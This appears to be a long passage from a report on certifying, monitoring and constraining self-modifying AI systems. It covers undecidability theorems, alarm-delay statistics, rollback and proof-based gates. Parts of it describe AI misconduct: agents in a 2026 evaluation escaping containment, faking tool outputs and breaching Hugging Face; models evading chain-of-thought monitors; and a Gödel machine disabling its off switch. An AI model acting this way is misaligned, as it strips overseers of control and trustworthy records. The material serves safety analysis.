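Gumbau Mezquita draws two conclusions from this about real certificates. One is that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next update. The other is that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

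The proof does not establish the claim about systems already known to be safe. A more direct version in the same paper shows why. It takes any program M and builds a system that waits for M to finish and then behaves like the safe program that the update will make unsafe. If M never finishes, the system never answers, which counts as unsafe. The system is therefore safe today only if M halts. Anyone who knows that the system is safe also knows that M halts, and therefore that the update will make the system unsafe. The undecidable question was whether the system is safe now, and anyone who has certified the system has already answered it.

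The paper's own example of an update rule contradicts the claim. In this example, a system is safe if it answers every input, and the update keeps its answer to input 0 but removes all the others, so every safe system becomes unsafe at its next update. The example satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, yet an algorithm that always predicts "safety will not survive" is right about every system known to be safe.

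The claim is true for some other update rules. Suppose every version of an agent obeys stop commands today, but the update makes the agent finish a program stored in its memory before it obeys. The updated agent will obey only if its stored program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every stored program. A certifier who knows nothing about the update rule or the agent's memory therefore cannot rely on an algorithm to determine whether the next version will be safe.

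A system can be certified even if its behaviour never stops changing. Again let "safe" mean that a system answers every input, and suppose the update rule depends on the system's answer to input 0. If that answer is 0, the next version never answers anything. If it is any other number, the next version answers every input with that number plus one. This rule satisfies all the theorem's assumptions. A system that starts by answering 1 to everything will answer 2 after the first update, 3 after the second, and so on. It will always answer, because adding one to a positive number never gives 0.

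That system is useless, but a similar principle applies to the scanner software in the section on product law, for which two tests covered every permitted threshold. Gumbau Mezquita partly accepts this point, agreeing that the theorem may not apply to a system limited to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though such a system would be somewhat less able to improve.

The paper also argues that a second AI system cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because the supervisor would need a supervisor too, and so on without end. The theorem behind this argument assumes that each supervisor also modifies itself, under an update rule that can make it unsafe. A laboratory could avoid that assumption by freezing the supervisor, but it would still have to show that the supervisor detects failures.

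### A system that passes every test and is never safe

In another theorem, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of unsafe versions that all pass testing. The evaluators test each version on a finite list of inputs, which may grow from one version to the next, and approve it if all the answers are correct. Each version answers correctly on the inputs its evaluators will test and incorrectly on every other input. For example, if the evaluators test inputs 0 to 500 this month, the current version fails from 501 onwards. If they add input 501 next month, the next version answers it correctly and fails from 502 onwards.

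The argument needs no advanced mathematics. Any finite test leaves some inputs untested, so a system can have a perfect test record over any number of updates and still fail constantly on the untested inputs. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that this does not show such a sequence is likely, and calls the actual behaviour of a particular system an empirical question.

The construction also requires the test inputs to be fixed in advance, which evaluators can avoid. Suppose they draw 500 tasks at random from ordinary use after the developer has fixed the version. A version that fails on 1% of such tasks would pass all 500 with probability

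0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

A system could not pass random tests by learning a known list of answers, but those tests would still miss very rare failures, for the reasons given in the section on fixed versions. The theorem also assumes that evaluators judge only the answers. A reviewer who could read the code of these versions would find a list of correct answers followed by an instruction to fail on everything else. Reading the code helps much less when the behaviour is stored in billions of weights.

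### Systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can check every AI system and propose building systems that an algorithm can check. A designer would start with components that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. The most important property would be that the system always halts.

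Ordinary neural networks always halt, because they have finitely many layers and each layer performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, an algorithm could in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and check each output. Melo and colleagues call this "decidable, though intractable". For a prompt of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, there would be about 10²⁴⁰⁸ inputs to check.

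They therefore suggest a less demanding design, in which a second program checks each output before release and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. However the network behaves, the combined system never releases a rejected output. The checker is easy to write if the rule is that the system must respond to a stop command by stopping, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises all malware.

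Even if a language model is guaranteed to halt after every answer, an agent that feeds those answers back into the model may run indefinitely. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest limiting the number of final states to around 32 so that specialists could examine each one. The counter works for a self-modifying agent only if the agent cannot edit it.

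Making other properties decidable requires the limit on input length as well as guaranteed halting, though Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if halting alone were enough. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs `program2` for n steps, and ignores stop commands only if `program2` has finished by then. It halts on every input. But some input makes it ignore stop commands if and only if `program2` eventually halts, so deciding whether it is safe on all inputs would again solve the halting problem. With both conditions met, an algorithm can decide whether the system is safe, but it may find that the system is unsafe.

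Franco and Gershenson report that agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. For example, suppose one agent can read passwords but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read passwords. Neither can leak a password alone, but together they can. Proving that each component is safe is therefore not enough without a proof about how they interact.

### The rejoinder about cost and size

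Gumbau Mezquita raises two objections to the halting-systems reply. The first is that checking even one finite system can be "PSPACE-hard", meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar result for tool-using agents with limits on their context, values and running time, even when the checker has a full description of the agent.

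These results describe the worst case. Gumbau Mezquita notes that not every property is this hard to check, and designers can choose systems that are easier to check than the worst case, such as the scanner with its adjustable threshold.

The other objection is that a self-modifying system might move to a larger computer or acquire more memory, so a certificate would have to cover every finite configuration. No algorithm can provide such a certificate in general. A program that halts uses finite memory, so it can finish on some finite machine. Deciding whether a program will misbehave on some finite machine can therefore be as hard as deciding whether it halts. Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) is the formal version of this argument.

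This objection applies only if the system may grow without limit. If an operator can enforce a total limit of, say, one terabyte on the system's code, weights and memory, every later version belongs to one finite set, and an algorithm could in principle examine them all. There would be far too many possible states to check one by one, so the objection about the amount of computation would remain. But the task would no longer be impossible, and a well-chosen design might make it manageable.

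### What the results mean for an approval

| What is proved | Main assumptions | What it means for an approval decision |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm decides a non-trivial behavioural property for all programs (Rice) | Any program, with unlimited time and memory | No universal checker exists, but a developer can still prove a property of one design |
| No algorithm can predict harm in every case (Alfonseca and colleagues) | The system can run any program on any input | Restrict what the system can run, or accept a stated error rate |
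| No automated gate or search avoids both bad acceptances and missed improvements (Moser and colleagues) | Unlimited running time, and updates that can depend on the gate | Choose a gate that rejects when in doubt, and accept some lost improvements |
| Exhaustive checking finds an improvement if one is available (Moser and colleagues) | Limits on running time and on the number of proposals | State the limits in the certificate, which covers only the score within them |
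| No algorithm decides for every program whether its safety status survives an update (Gumbau Mezquita) | An update rule that spoils at least one safe program; current safety may be unknown | Ask for a proof about the particular system and its update rule |
| Some sequence of versions passes every test and is always unsafe (Gumbau Mezquita) | Finite tests, fixed in advance, that judge only answers | Draw test tasks at random after the version is fixed, and inspect the code where possible |
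| An algorithm can check a system that always halts (Melo and colleagues) | Inputs of fixed length and a computable definition of acceptable output | Approval still depends on the result of the check, which may cost too much to run |
| No algorithm can check safety on all finite machines (Gumbau Mezquita) | No upper limit on the system's size | Enforce a cap on size, and favour designs that are easy to check |

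## What monitoring can detect after a change, and how late

A gate that sometimes errs will let some unsafe versions through, and no general algorithm can predict which ones. Monitoring has to find them while they are in use. Its advantage over tests before release is that it observes the version people are using, on the tasks they bring to it. But it usually detects a failure only after it has happened.

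Monitoring takes five steps. People or programs record what the system does, judge which actions were failures, raise an alarm if failures become too frequent, decide how to respond, and intervene. A delay or mistake in any step lets an unsafe version keep running.

### How a change can break each step

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects practitioners' difficulties with monitoring from 87 publications and three workshops with over 250 participants. It does not measure how common each difficulty is. It covers deployed AI in general, but several of the difficulties get worse when a system changes itself.

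A useful record shows what the system did, what information it had and which version was running. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that logging is hard when the parts of a system run on different computers. If CodeBot writes itself a new tool, that tool may do things that no existing log covers. Oxford AIGI suggests requiring detailed logs of what a model learned in use, so that investigators can trace a change in behaviour to its source. Even a complete log of ordinary work may contain no evidence about whether people can still control the system. CodeBot could become unwilling in March to obey stop commands, and the log would not show this until somebody issued one.

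To judge an action, a reviewer needs to know what the right action would have been. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that such reference answers often arrive late, cost too much or do not exist. Suppose the chest scanner from the section on product law updates every hour, and a disease it missed is discovered after three months. The version that made the error is then about 2,200 updates old. An automated reviewer is faster, but its developer will have checked it against the old version's mistakes, and the reviewer may not recognise new ones.

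An alarm needs a baseline and a threshold. Workshop participants wanted both but had no agreed way to set them. Oxford AIGI proposes "drift bounds", which would trigger a new evaluation whenever a model moves too far from the state evaluators examined. The baseline has to remain the approved version, because a monitor that compares each version only with its predecessor can miss drift that accumulates in small steps.

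The last two steps require people with authority and a plan. Some participants did not know who could act on a finding, or what the plan was after an anomaly. With a self-modifying system, staff may also have to make decisions about a version that is no longer running. To intervene, they need controls that still work and an earlier version worth restoring.

### How many failures come before the alarm

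Simple statistics give the delay in the alarm step. Suppose CodeBot fails in 1 of every 10,000 interactions when a regulator approves it, and an update then raises the rate to 1 in 1,000. One failure proves little, because the approved version also failed sometimes. A cumulative-sum test, a standard method in industrial quality control, adds up the evidence by keeping a running score:

- For each failure, add ln(0.001/0.0001), or about 2.3.
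- For each interaction without a failure, subtract ln(0.9999/0.999), or about 0.0009.
- If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.

Each amount measures how strongly the observation favours the higher failure rate over the approved one. If the alarm sounds when the score reaches ln(1,000,000), about 13.8, false alarms will average at most one per million reviewed interactions.

Before the update, about 10,000 clean interactions separate one failure from the next and subtract 9 points, so the score usually returns to zero. Afterwards, only about 1,000 clean interactions come between failures, and the score climbs by about 1.4 per failure, or 0.0014 per reviewed interaction. Therefore

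delay ≈ ln(1,000,000) / 0.0014 ≈ 10,000 reviewed interactions

which include about 10 failures. If the developer reviews a random 1% of interactions, the delay is about a million interactions. Users then meet about 1,000 failures, and nobody reviews about 990 of them.

A different test would not detect a change much sooner, because the cumulative-sum test already has the shortest worst-case delay for a given false alarm rate. Other parts of the monitoring setup matter more, as the table shows. Every row assumes that the developer reviews 1% of interactions and tunes the test to that row's change.

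| Situation | Reviewed interactions before the alarm | Failures that users meet |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten times as many false alarms allowed | 8,200 | 820 |
| The failure rate only doubles, to 2 in 10,000 | 360,000 | 7,200 |
| The reviewer misses half of all failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good interactions | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| A filter selects the 1% to review, and that 1% contains half of all failures | 200 | 20 |

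The doubled rate takes longest to detect because it differs so little from the approved one. A test tuned to detect a tenfold rise would be even worse at detecting a doubling, since its score would keep drifting back to zero. The imperfect reviewer hinders detection most, because false flags hide much of the rise in real failures. The filter helps a great deal, but only while it still selects the right interactions. Developers build such filters from failures they have seen, and a change the system makes to itself may cause failures in interactions the filter doesn't select.

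A loss of controllability takes even longer to detect, because operators issue few stop commands. Suppose an update raises the share of stop commands that CodeBot ignores from 1% to 10%, and the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 commands. The same calculation gives a detection delay of about 48 commands. An operator who issues ten a month would wait almost five months. Hourly drills would reduce that to about two days, if CodeBot could not tell a drill from a real command.

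### When the system updates every hour

Suppose CodeBot handles a million interactions a day and updates itself every hour. With 1% under review, the alarm in the original example comes about a day after the harmful update. By then, 24 versions have been in use.

If later versions inherit the fault, a score that carries over from version to version will still reveal it, but the alarm does not show which update caused it. The last time the score was zero gives a rough estimate of which update did, because reviewed failures occur only about every 2.4 hours even at the higher rate.

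If the fault lasts for one version and then disappears, users encounter about 42 failures in that hour. Reviewers have a 66% chance of seeing none of them. Restarting the score with each version would be worse, because the evidence would never accumulate. To expect an alarm within the hour, the developer would have to review about 24% of all interactions, and the alarm would come just as the next version took over.

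NIST's workshops did not settle how often to monitor or which events should trigger a new evaluation. Rao and colleagues list both as open questions. In this example, an alarm would give useful information about the version in use only if the time between updates were much longer than the detection delay.

### The uncertified period

A developer can also test each new version directly instead of waiting for failures in use. If the version starts work before its test has finished, everything it does in between is unchecked. This interval is the uncertified period. For a test that takes c minutes and a system that updates every u minutes,

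share of working time that is uncertified = c/u, up to a maximum of 1

With hourly updates and a 20-minute test, CodeBot is uncertified a third of the time, or for about 333,000 interactions a day. If the test takes 90 minutes, the next update replaces each version before its result arrives, so CodeBot never runs a certified version. A faster test shortens the uncertified period but cannot eliminate it as long as each version starts working before its test is finished.

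Pausing the system during each test removes the untested period, but in the 20-minute example CodeBot would be unavailable for eight hours a day. A less disruptive solution is to keep the previous version running until the new one passes, though this takes extra computing power and delays each improvement. The previous version must also stay fixed in the meantime, so anything it learns has to wait for the next test. This is easy for a coding assistant that updates in batches but awkward for an agent that needs to remember its recent actions.

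Oxford AIGI warns that if the system learns from everything it encounters, frequent tests become part of its training, so it might learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. A test before release finds only the faults it covers, so the detection delays above still apply to other faults.

### Harm that can wait and harm that cannot

Whether a late alarm is acceptable depends on what the failures do. If each of CodeBot's 1,000 failures leaves a bug that takes ten minutes to fix, fixing them all takes about 170 hours. A company might reasonably accept that in return for a system that keeps improving.

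A developer could not accept a delay in detection if each failure published somebody's medical records. Even if the developer reviewed every interaction without error, the alarm would come after about ten failures. It could not come before the sixth, because each failure adds only 2.3 to a score that must reach 13.8. The developer could instead set the alarm to go off at the first failure, but one patient's records would already be public. Monitoring can only prevent a repetition of irreversible harm, so something else must block the action before it happens.

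Some harm is reversible at first and becomes permanent later. A company can replace an exposed password if it finds out before anyone uses it. A bug that CodeBot wrote this morning is easy to remove, but within a month other software may depend on the faulty code. A permission granted because harm can be reversed therefore needs a limit on the total time taken to detect and repair that harm.

### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face breach

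Other steps in monitoring can take longer than raising the alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Agents running on those models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident did not involve self-modification, but its monitoring is unusually well documented. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report.

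| Date | Who noticed what | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw unauthorised messages between agents and forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool alerted staff, who traced unusual network activity to the evaluation | On-call staff advised that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
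| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach of its systems, which had taken place from 11 to 13 July | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity | OpenAI began to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach | It told Hugging Face and stopped the evaluations |

OpenAI's staff had three chances to act before the breach began, the last one six days earlier. Each time, someone had noticed a real warning sign. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company did not yet understand what the messages and the internet access meant for containment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The failures were mainly in judging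 the evidence and deciding how to respond, and more sensitive alarms would not have corrected them.

These dates rest on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents communicated without permission between 7 and 13 July and 700 joined the attack. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and of its own investigation, so the outside investigators did not examine who had noticed what.

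Their findings are relevant to record-keeping, though. More than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they studied contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately faked. The fake outputs they saw were obvious tests of the technique, and they saw no agent succeed in altering the original source of the transcripts. An agent that can rewrite its own code might also be able to rewrite its logging, unless the logs are kept somewhere it cannot reach.

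OpenAI has since changed the decision rule. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the evaluation after the alert of 27 June, since responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight, after improving its detection of this kind of behaviour, so it does not show how quickly the monitoring would detect a new kind.

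### What a rollback has to restore

The response in early July also shows how a partial rollback fails. When OpenAI rebuilt the internal service on 6 July, it erased the agents' messages and blocked the route they had used to gain control, but it kept the same models. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and found a new way to exchange messages. According to OpenAI, these agents had trained during the weeks when unauthorised communication was possible.

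The later clean-up was much wider. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and started rebuilding servers, a database and storage. They also locked away the weights of the internal research model that had driven most of the attack, and stopped training or running that model and those derived from it. But on 29 July, six days after reporting the family shut down, they found another copy from the same model family. In a separate test on 19 July, agents from a different model had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents left behind.

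For a self-modifying system, restoring the weights is likewise only part of the job. An operator who wants the January CodeBot back must also restore its memory, tools, code and workflow. The operator then has to deal with what later versions did outside CodeBot, including:

- accounts, passwords and permissions they obtained
- processes they started that are still running
- files and data they changed
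- notes and skills that other agents copied from them
- models whose training used their output

A rollback cannot undo everything. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that models with published weights are "impossible to retract", because anyone may have downloaded them. A full rollback also restores old faults. If CodeBot learned in April to avoid a common security mistake, the January version will make it again.

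An operator can find out whether a rollback works only by trying one. In a realistic rehearsal, the operator would let a copy of CodeBot modify itself for a week, restore the earlier version, and repeat the original tests. The operator would also search the surrounding systems for anything the later versions left behind.

### Written reasoning as an early signal

Counting failures is a slow way to detect a problem because the failures have to happen first. OpenAI's new alarms rely partly on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. The signal was strong in the July incident, since OpenAI found the models "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the evaluation.

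The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. This means that less of the information that would expose misbehaviour appears in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI adds that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests that instructed the model to evade them, and OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

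A fall in alerts is hard to interpret because it can result from less misbehaviour, weaker detection, or both. Suppose a new version misbehaves half as often as the old one, and the monitor catches half as large a share of the cases. Alerts then fall by 75%, although misbehaviour has fallen by only 50%. If misbehaviour had stayed the same, the weaker detection alone would still have cut alerts by half.

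A model's design can also make its reasoning harder to monitor. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company behind Astra to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive models to keep their reasoning readable.

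A self-modifying system's written reasoning could become less useful for monitoring without anyone intending it. If its gate rewards speed, it may select versions that write shorter reasoning. If the gate favours versions that cause fewer alerts, it may select those that write less about what they are doing. To check for this, a developer can plant known misbehaviour in test sessions for each version and measure how much of it the monitor catches. Without this check, an absence of alerts is weak evidence of safety.

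### Does a probe survive further training?

Interpretability research offers a way to monitor a model without relying on what it writes. Researchers look for the internal features that produce a behaviour such as refusal, then monitor those features, for example with the probes described in the section on fixed versions. Oxford AIGI sees three possible advantages: checking 50 known features takes less work than trying countless prompts, a program could repeat the check after every batch of updates, and damage to a feature might show before the model's behaviour changes.

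All of this requires the features to keep their meaning while the model learns. Oxford AIGI cautions that current methods describe a fixed model and that no mature method tracks how features change through learning. Hua and colleagues provide some encouraging evidence, since their steering adjustment for a test-aware model still worked after further training. This shows that further training need not destroy such a feature, but they studied only one model with one trained behaviour, and they were steering the model rather than monitoring it.

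A probe can also fail without any visible sign. In the simplest case, it measures a model's internal activity along one direction. Suppose harmful and harmless requests lie three standard deviations apart in that direction, and the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless requests cause an alert. The probe then catches about 75% of harmful ones. If training rotates the relevant direction by 60 degrees and changes nothing else, the separation along the old direction shrinks to

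3 × cos 60° = 1.5 standard deviations

and the probe catches only about 20%. Harmless requests still cause alerts 1% of the time, so a developer who watched only the false alarm rate would see nothing wrong.

A developer could detect a loss of that size with little effort by keeping some known harmful requests to test the probe. Out of 20 such requests, the intact probe would flag about 15 and the damaged one about 4. The developer would have to repeat the check after every update to the weights, which would lengthen the uncertified period. The stored requests would also have to resemble the harm the new version is likely to do.

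A probe reads only the model, so it can miss changes made outside the weights. AFlow's workflow discarded most of the refusals its model produced, and a probe for refusal could have worked perfectly on every attempt without detecting that loss.

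## Limiting what a system may change about itself

Gates and monitors let a system propose any change, and people then try to find out whether the change does harm. A developer can instead permit only updates that can be shown to preserve a stated property. If the property holds today, it will then hold for every later version, even though nobody knows what those versions will be. But the system must forgo all other updates, including good ones.

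### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). Its initial program does ordinary work and also searches for proofs. The program contains axioms, statements it treats as true, about its hardware, code, environment and rewards. It tries out rewrites of its code paired with candidate proofs. If it proves that making a rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone, it makes the rewrite. Utility is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

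The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. It must be better than leaving the code alone, which includes the option of continuing to search and finding a better rewrite, so a small gain that blocked a larger one would fail the test. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that each rewrite is the best choice available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

The axioms are hard to get right. For CodeBot, somebody would have to write axioms describing how customers react to its code, and a proof from false axioms can justify a harmful rewrite. The proof also covers only the rewrite's utility, not whether people can still control the machine. Schmidhuber points out that the utility function takes into account actions that extend the machine's expected lifespan. If a shutdown would reduce the machine's reward, it might prove that disabling its off switch is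 beneficial, and then disable it. A developer who wants proofs for safety would have to require a different proof, one showing that the off switch still works after the rewrite.

Any gate that requires proofs must reject some improvements. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. A machine with limited time also misses proofs that take too long to find. Moser and colleagues show that a proof-checking gate misses infinitely many improvements under their score, which is 1 for a program that halts and outputs 1. Suppose the current program runs forever and a candidate outputs 1. The candidate is better, but proving this requires proving that the current program never halts. A gate that could do this for every such program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. If the gate failed on only finitely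 many programs, a programmer could list them, and the gate and the list together would still solve the halting problem.

People routinely accept updates on weaker evidence than proof, so the limits of proof matter more than Schmidhuber suggests. He is untroubled by them because he thinks people could not do much about an unprovable improvement either. Nobody knows how to prove that a change to billions of weights makes a language model more useful, so a Gödel machine built around one would probably reject nearly every change.

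### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that builds a successor has a further problem if both use the same proof system, T. Suppose the machine will build the successor only if it can prove in T that the successor's actions will be safe. The successor follows the same rule, so it acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. To trust it in general, the machine needs this principle:

if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe

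According to Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only when T already proves X, even though most people who use T would accept the principle. The machine therefore cannot approve the successor on general grounds. It would have to prove for itself that each of the successor's actions is safe, and a successor worth building will find proofs that the machine has not found. LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it creates versions of itself that create further versions, and it is hard to know whether they all keep the original goals.

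The machine could reason in a stronger system that assumes T's proofs are true. Its successor would then have only T, the next one would need a weaker system, and the chain would end after a fixed number of generations. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility, and credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The results concern idealised agents, and a certificate based on them would presumably be probabilistic too.

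Certification is simpler if the proof checker stays outside the system. If people have independent reasons to trust a fixed checker, the system never has to establish that its own proofs are reliable, and each update needs only a proof that it preserves the stated property. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research, similarly suggests assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while the AI it trains becomes very powerful. The system then cannot improve that fixed level.

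### Limiting how far the weights may move

Scrivens, whose theorem about classifiers appeared in the section on accumulating errors, proposes a gate that accepts a new version if its weights are close enough to those of a version that has passed a safety test.

In the obstacle course, let m be the safety margin, the closest that the approved controller brings the robot to an obstacle. Let L be a sensitivity bound, meaning that if the weights move by a distance D, the robot's path shifts by at most L × D. The robot then stays clear of the obstacles as long as L × D is less than m, so the gate can

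accept the update if D < m/L

For one controller with 240 weights, m = 0.3260 and L = 44.57, which gives a limit of

0.3260 / 44.57 ≈ 0.00731

D is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing one weight by 0.005 gives D = 0.005, which is within the limit. Changing all 240 weights by 0.0005 each gives D = 0.0005 × √240 ≈ 0.0077, which is slightly over the limit.

Scrivens calls a gate sound if everything it accepts is safe, and this gate is sound if m and L are correct. It correctly accepted all 500 random updates, and each check was about 20,000 times faster than the test that defined safety. But Scrivens had made these updates about 30 times smaller than those the classifiers had judged, and the gate accepted none at the original size. Searching for better weights inside one permitted region improved a controller's performance by about 3%.

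### Proved limits and estimated ones

Scrivens estimated the value 44.57 by changing the weights in 250 random directions and 50 directions along single weights, taking the largest observed effect, and multiplying it by 2.5 for safety. This method can miss a dangerous direction. Suppose the robot's path were sensitive to only one combination of the 240 weights. The largest effect among 250 random directions would typically be about a fifth of the true maximum, and multiplying by 2.5 would raise it to only about half. The gate would then permit changes about twice as large as it should.

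Scrivens also derives sensitivity bounds mathematically for controllers of several sizes, and these bounds lead to much smaller limits. The estimates in this table again come from sampled directions, with the same safety factor of 2.5.

| Weights in the controller | Estimated limit on D | Proved limit on D |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 0.0262 | 0.0021 |
| 2,688 | 0.0346 | 0.00017 |
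| 17,408 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 |

For the largest controller, the proved limit is almost 800 times smaller than the estimated one. The update sizes that Scrivens gives for useful progress match the estimated limits, so a developer who wanted the proved guarantee would have to shrink the updates by the same factor.

Even if L were proved, the margin m would still come from a finite test. Scrivens measured m on 100 fixed pairs of starting points and targets. The guarantee covers every set of weights within the limit, but only for those 100 pairs.

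When the system reaches the edge of the permitted region, it has to stop improving or obtain a new approval. Scrivens tests the best version found so far, measures m and L again, and draws a new region around that version. Repeating this lets the system move any distance from its starting point, but each new centre depends on another finite test. Ten successive regions raised the obstacle-course score by about 10%. In the run that Scrivens reports in full, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050. On a robot-arm task with obstacles, one of five such runs accepted 6 unsafe updates in 400 checks. That cannot happen if m and L are both correct, so at least one was measured wrongly.

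### The test on Qwen2.5-7B

Scrivens then applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion weights. The experiment used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set, in this case about 1.26 million. With a margin of 1.0 and an estimated sensitivity of 90.59, the model could move up to 0.0110 from the last checked version without a new safety check. A training step that went further triggered a check, and if the new version passed, later distances were measured from it.

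| | Check with 10 prompts | Check with 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps accepted on distance alone | 158 of 200 | 151 of 200 |
| Safety checks | 42 | 49 |
| Checks failed | 0 | 20 |
| Final model passed | Yes | No |

With the smaller check, the model ended up 234 times as far from its starting point as the limit for a single region, without a detected violation. The larger check, which covered five kinds of attack, found violations that the smaller one could not detect. The final model trained with the larger check failed it, so the procedure did not keep the model safe by its own standard. Either the distance rule had passed an unsafe step or training continued after a rejection.

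The margin is also questionable. It appears to be the share of prompts on which the model behaved safely, and the final model failed with a score of 0.98. If a drop of 0.02 is enough to make the model unsafe, a margin of 1.0 is far too large. Scrivens presents the experiment as a test of the mechanism, not of whether the safety check was adequate. He also states that the zero-risk claim at this scale depends on the estimated sensitivity. In a smaller experiment on GPT-2, the gate accepted about 35% of safe updates, again under an estimated limit. Computing a proved limit for a large language model remains an open problem.

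### The capacity condition

A distance limit covers only weights. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) propose a condition that can also cover changes to code, tools and memory. They ask when a system that changes how it learns can still learn reliably from a finite number of examples. An update may raise the system's score on its own measure of success while destroying this ability, a conflict they call the utility–learning tension.

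The condition concerns capacity, which is how flexible the system's available rules are. It is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, a rule might label points on a line as positive or negative according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 3 can cross zero at most three times, so rules of this kind can produce any labelling of 4 points but not of 5, and their capacity is 4. If the system keeps raising the degree because each increase improves the fit, it can eventually fit any labels, even random ones, and a good fit is then no evidence about new cases.

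Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps a learning guarantee valid for every data distribution if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach has a capacity below some fixed number. Limiting the capacity at each moment is not enough. A system that held one polynomial at a time would have zero capacity at any moment, but if it could switch to any other polynomial, the set of rules it could reach would have infinite capacity.

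Their proposed gate accepts an update only if it meets two requirements:

- The error on held-out examples falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for measurement error in each version and τ is the required real gain.
- The new rules belong to a family, fixed in advance, with a capacity of at most K.

With high probability, each accepted update then lowers the true error by at least τ. The guarantee also limits how many updates the gate can accept. If the system starts with an error of 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 updates.

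The experiments use small classifiers and artificial data. In one, the system could raise the degree of its polynomial up to 30, with 150 training examples, 60 held-out examples and 35% of the labels flipped. Wang and colleagues compared their gate with more permissive rules, including one that accepted any increase in capacity that did not worsen the fit to the training data. Their gate capped capacity at 31. If capacity is the degree plus one, as it is for points on a line, no proposal could have exceeded the cap, so only the test on held-out examples could have rejected anything. The other experiment kept the family of classifiers fixed and compared a limit on the total amount of training with a run of 50,000 steps. These experiments can illustrate overfitting, but they are not evidence about language models.

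Large models would need a discouragingly large number of held-out examples. The measurement error ε is roughly √(K/n), where K is the model's capacity and n is the number of examples. A network with 7 billion weights has a capacity of at least about 7 billion, so an ε of one percentage point would take around 70 trillion examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often generalise far better than such worst-case formulas predict, but argue that nothing guarantees this will continue once the system can keep adding capacity. The theorems also assume that the data come from one unchanging distribution, which is unlikely for an agent that learns from its users.

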